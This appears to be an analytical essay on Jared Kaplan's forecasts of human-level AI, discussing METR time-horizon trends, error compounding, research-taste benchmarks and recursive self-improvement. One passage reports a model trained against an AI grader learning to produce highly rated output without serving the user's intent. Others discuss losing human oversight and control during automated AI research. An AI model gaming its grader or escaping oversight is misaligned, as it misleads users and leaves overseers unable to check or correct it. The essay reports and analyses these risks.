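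This explains how a small improvement can double task length, but not why task length keeps doubling. Each doubling requires the model to miss half as many errors, so missed errors would have to halve every seven months. Because compute grows exponentially, a power law could produce that, but only a steep one. At Kaplan's three- to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, missed errors would have to fall as a power of compute with an exponent between about 0.5 and 1.1, compared with 0.05 for loss in the 2020 scaling law. Error-catching would therefore have to improve far faster with scale than text prediction does, and nobody has measured whether it does.

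There is some direct evidence that models got better at handling mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its attempts, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, twice as many as GPT-4, though its failures came on harder tasks.

### An experiment with running sums

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests the related idea that small gains in accuracy compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the achievable length from 69 steps to 138, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point.

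The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests whether a model can keep carrying out simple steps correctly. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models completed many more turns without an error than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though the researchers tested at most four sizes per model family.

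Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but models trained with RL to reason before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

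Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

The experiment supports the compounding part of Kaplan's explanation better than the self-correction part. Its measure of success ignores corrections, and the reasoning models seem to have avoided the effects of their earlier errors by not looking back at them. Prompting ordinary models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

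### Random slips or missing skills?

Many AI failures look more like missing skills than like random slips that a more careful model would catch. In METR's repeated runs of tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were mostly random slips, a model would sometimes pass and sometimes fail at the same task. If each attempt were close to a coin toss, only a few percent of tasks would turn out the same way in all six of METR's usual runs.

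Ord no longer holds that the failure rate is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that the rate declines as a task goes on, and shows that METR's success curves can't establish this either. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall even if it is constant within each task.

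Repeated runs are a better test of the half-life model. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding four times out of four is as likely as completing one task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the usual one. In an analysis that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 times shorter. Either the failure rate rises during a task, or the time a task takes humans is a loose guide to how difficult it is for AI. Kaplan's guess is probably part of the explanation, but the half-life model is too simple to support it.

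### What the horizon leaves out

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at areas beyond software, such as self-driving, and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

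A constant gap of this kind delays Kaplan's forecast without refuting it. A factor of 40 is a little over five doublings, or about three years at the seven-month pace. A widening gap would be a more serious problem, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. Naam compared data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. The comparison is weaker because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into task lengths instead of using horizons that METR had measured, and because the growth data cover only four months at one company. Still, the data are evidence about the work that Kaplan's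 argument is meant to cover.

METR's own results show a similar pattern for work that calls for judgement. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, test results can overstate the quality of the work. According to a study listed in METR's *Notes*, about half of the code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers.

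A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. Kaplan told the founders that some tasks need 99.9%, and advised them to build products for which 70 or 80% is enough. In the METR study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. At seven months per doubling, the 80% horizon therefore reaches a given length 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizon does. Above 80%, the gap depends on the curve used to relate success rate to task length. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon. With METR's curve, it is about 200 times shorter if the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has.

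Rising running costs may account for some of the growth, a possibility Filan (2026) raised with a co-author of the METR study in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR checks that each model had enough tokens, so its chart doesn't compare models at equal cost. But money alone wouldn't have given older models long horizons. GPT-4 often repeated the same failed action, and a larger budget would have paid for more repetition. Sinha and colleagues found that running a model many times and taking the majority answer helped only a little. A chart of horizons at a fixed cost per task would show how much of the trend remains.

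Researchers don't agree on what drives the trend, so the shape of the future curve is also uncertain. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI able to do everything people can would have no limit on task length. In one AI Futures Project forecasting model, changing the assumption about how quickly that happens can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

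## What Kaplan says is missing, and what human-level AI would mean

In the Y Combinator talk, Kaplan said that even if the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling, it would still need three main things: knowledge of the organisation it works in, memory of the task it is doing, and oversight, by which he meant reward signals for work whose quality is hard to judge. Models would also need training on more complex tasks and more kinds of data, up to robotics, but he considered that simpler.

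### Knowing the organisation

A model starts each job with what Kaplan called a "blank slate". Someone who has worked at a company for years knows things that often aren't written down, such as which systems break easily, who has to approve a change and why last year's attempt failed. Kaplan wanted models that could work in companies and governments with this kind of context, but he didn't say how to train them. Such context can make a big difference. In METR's coding tests, the people who maintained the code were many times faster than outside contractors.

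According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handles gaps in its instructions better than earlier models. It fills routine ones from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. A sensible new employee does the same but still lacks the years of experience.

The obstacle is that a model's parameters stop changing when training ends. An OpenAI researcher writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are "literally frozen" from then on and learn only superficially. So everything a model needs to know about a company has to be given to it repeatedly as text.

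This works best where most of the work is already text. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks was 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and an AI company full of programmers is probably one of the easiest organisations for Claude to work in.

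### Memory across a long task

Kaplan used "memory" to mean keeping track of progress on a particular task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task produces far more than that. Claude 4, new at the time of the talk, could save notes as files and retrieve them later, which let it keep working across many context windows. Kaplan said this was the feature he was most excited about, because it would make longer tasks possible.

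OpenAI took a similar approach. Its coding tool, Codex, used to summarise the work so far whenever the context window filled up. Each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental method that keeps notes across windows and leaves earlier windows searchable. If the notes omit a test result, the model can still look it up.

Of the missing pieces, memory has advanced the most. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which would be hard without some way to keep track of the work. But notes don't make a model better at its job the way practice does. The OpenAI researcher compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories. Good notes would help such a person finish a project, but they would still be relying on the notes after a year.

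### Grading work that has no clear right answer

Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to jokes, poems or the choice of a research project than to code or maths, because no program can check whether the result is good. The problem is worse for long tasks. Kaplan gave the example of training a model to become a tenured professor. The model would get a single yes or no after six or seven years, which he called "ridiculous".

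Kaplan's preferred solution was a second AI model that supervises the first while it works and tells it which parts are going well or badly. Anthropic was already doing this to some extent. If it didn't work well enough, developers could keep building longer and more complex tasks and training models on them. He called this the "worst case for AI progress", and thought the money at stake would lead companies to do it if necessary.

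This worst case is his main answer to skeptics, since it needs no new idea. But building more tasks can replace the AI grader only where there is already a reliable way to grade the work. A developer can write a longer programming task with a test at the end, but a longer task in research strategy still needs someone to judge the strategy.

Kaplan also said in the same session that people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, but that an AI's ability to judge work is much closer to its ability to produce it. He meant this as a reason for people to act as managers who check AI's work. It also suggests that an AI grader may miss many of the mistakes made by the model it grades.

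A model can also learn to get high grades without doing what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misreads what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, and he doesn't show that AI grading caused the behaviour, but heavy training against an imperfect grader would be expected to produce it.

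### Can AI recognise good research?

Kaplan named research taste as one skill that needs better reward signals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

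The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Part of the failure arose because, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, though their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues report in the full *TASTE* paper that hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Developers can probably fix a bias like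 this.

The human judgments in the experiment may be the bigger problem for Kaplan. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. The 92 pairs are therefore the clear cases, and even their labels show which projects researchers preferred rather than which would have succeeded. A company that wants to train an AI grader for research taste has little reliable data to use.

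AI does much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery, which existing benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

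Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments once someone has set the research problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. So models already have the kind of research taste that gets quick feedback.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found the opposite weakness. It had six models write over 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models found the same broad directions as the scientists but rarely the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most on their chance of success.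 These results may differ from those of *TasteVal* because the models in *IdeaTaste* had to choose an approach without trying anything out, while those in *TasteVal* could learn from each result.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off track, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge with access to how the session ended rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, released five months later, the figure was 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The trend is encouraging for Kaplan's case, but the models were still far from matching researchers at their best.

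### What "human-level" means, and when

Kaplan uses "human-level AI" to mean more than a machine as clever as one person. In the talk he imagined millions of AI models working together, doing the work of whole organisations and eventually of the entire scientific community. They might make 50 years' worth of progress in theoretical physics in days or weeks. He chose that field because, like mathematics, it can advance by thought alone. Biology would be slower, because work with cells and patients takes time.

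Much of this would come from the number of AIs and their speed. A company that has one AI able to do a physicist's job can run a million copies. But the copies would need to divide up the work, share what they learn and drop bad ideas, which takes the organisational knowledge and judgement that Kaplan listed as missing.

Kaplan's predicted dates have been fairly consistent. On 8 April 2025, he gave a talk titled *Human Level AI by 2030* at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics. At Y Combinator two months later, he said only that models might take on tasks of weeks, months or years "over the next few years". In a December 2025 interview with The Guardian, he said he expected AI to be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years, so by the end of 2028.

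This is more cautious than Anthropic's official position. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. By mid-2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, so Kaplan's later date looks more realistic.

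### The decision to let AI train itself

The Guardian interview was mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Kaplan thought that between 2027 and 2030 humanity would have to decide whether to allow recursive self-improvement, which he called "the ultimate risk".

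Kaplan was optimistic about keeping AI in line with human interests up to roughly human intelligence. He worried about what comes after, when an AI about as smart as its makers would build a smarter one, which would build another, and nobody could know where the process would end. His main fears were that people might lose control of the systems or stop understanding their behavior, and that even if the process stayed under control, someone could use the technology to seize power.

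A year later the process is partly under way. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they used to in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate is hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

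Humans still choose the research directions at Anthropic. The company expects a period in which AI does most of the development work while humans set goals and judge results. It has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

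Kaplan's wording is firmer than in 2025, when he described the matter as a future choice, but it still allows self-improvement that people oversee. How much protection that offers depends on what counts as oversight. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that automating AI research necessarily reduces oversight, because people end up reading reports on experiments that AIs designed and ran. This objection is strongest for research that is hard to judge. If experts often disagree about which of two short proposals is better, supervising thousands of AI-run projects will be much harder.

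### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, doubts that the missing pieces are simple. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The models score highly on difficult tests but fail at ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

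Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He argued that models resemble the first student because companies train them on huge collections of problems, often chosen to resemble the benchmarks. He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that the field needed to return to looking for new ideas.

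Sutskever agrees with Kaplan that scaling improves models. He also thinks that learning from a long task is inefficient if feedback comes only at the end, and that a model able to judge partial progress would help. This is close to Kaplan's proposal for AI graders. Their dates overlap too. Sutskever expected an AI that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years, so between 2030 and 2045.

Kaplan thinks that adding enough training tasks, of enough length and variety, will eventually produce broadly human-level AI. Sutskever thinks this will produce a model that is good at those tasks and others like them. A person can learn an unfamiliar job from a little experience, and he thinks that giving a machine this ability requires a discovery about how to learn.

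Kaplan also counts AI as human-level if it can do the work, however much training that took, whereas Sutskever wants a machine that can learn the work quickly. Kaplan could therefore be right about what AI can do in 2030 even if Sutskever is right about how poorly it learns. In an interview reproduced in TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025), Kaplan accepted that pretraining data would eventually run short, but thought RL was "much less fully tapped". That is a reason to expect more progress from training on tasks, despite the ceilings researchers have found in individual RL runs, but it doesn't answer the point about generalisation.

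The OpenAI researcher quoted earlier takes a position between them. The researcher agrees that models need an extraordinary amount of data and lag far behind people in learning from experience, but no longer expects this to stop their abilities from growing rapidly. Anthropic also concedes part of Sutskever's case by considering a future in which more compute and data can't produce great research judgement and the field needs a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the design behind current models. The company thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. The *TASTE* scores, published later, are an exception so far.

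### Breadth, depth and the Riemann hypothesis

At Y Combinator, Kaplan distinguished two kinds of intellectual work. Some problems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, need depth, and a mathematician might work on one for a decade. Others, especially in biology and perhaps in psychology or history, need breadth, because solving them means combining knowledge from many areas. Pretraining gives a model far more knowledge than any human expert has, so he suspected that the largest untapped gains were in problems that need breadth. He also noted that AI was making a lot of progress on deep work such as hard maths and coding.

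Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the deepest problems in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words quoted by Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

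The proof shows that AI can contribute decisively to the kind of work Kaplan used as his contrast. He underestimated how soon depth would produce something spectacular, or at least expected the surprises elsewhere. He may still be right about breadth, which could have helped here, since a model that knows all of mathematics can borrow a method from a distant field. The proof also weakens any version of Sutskever's argument in which models only succeed on problems close to ones they have practised. But mathematics is among the subjects companies train models on most, so we can infer little from the proof about how quickly a model could learn an unfamiliar job.

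It is also a poor test of the three missing pieces. Working on the Riemann hypothesis requires no knowledge of any company. A long proof does require keeping track of earlier results, but a Lean file can store each one in computer-checked form, a far better record than most projects have. Lean also removes most of the difficulty of grading, because a finished proof either passes or fails. And Claude didn't need taste to choose the problem, since mathematicians had known for more than a century that it was worth solving.
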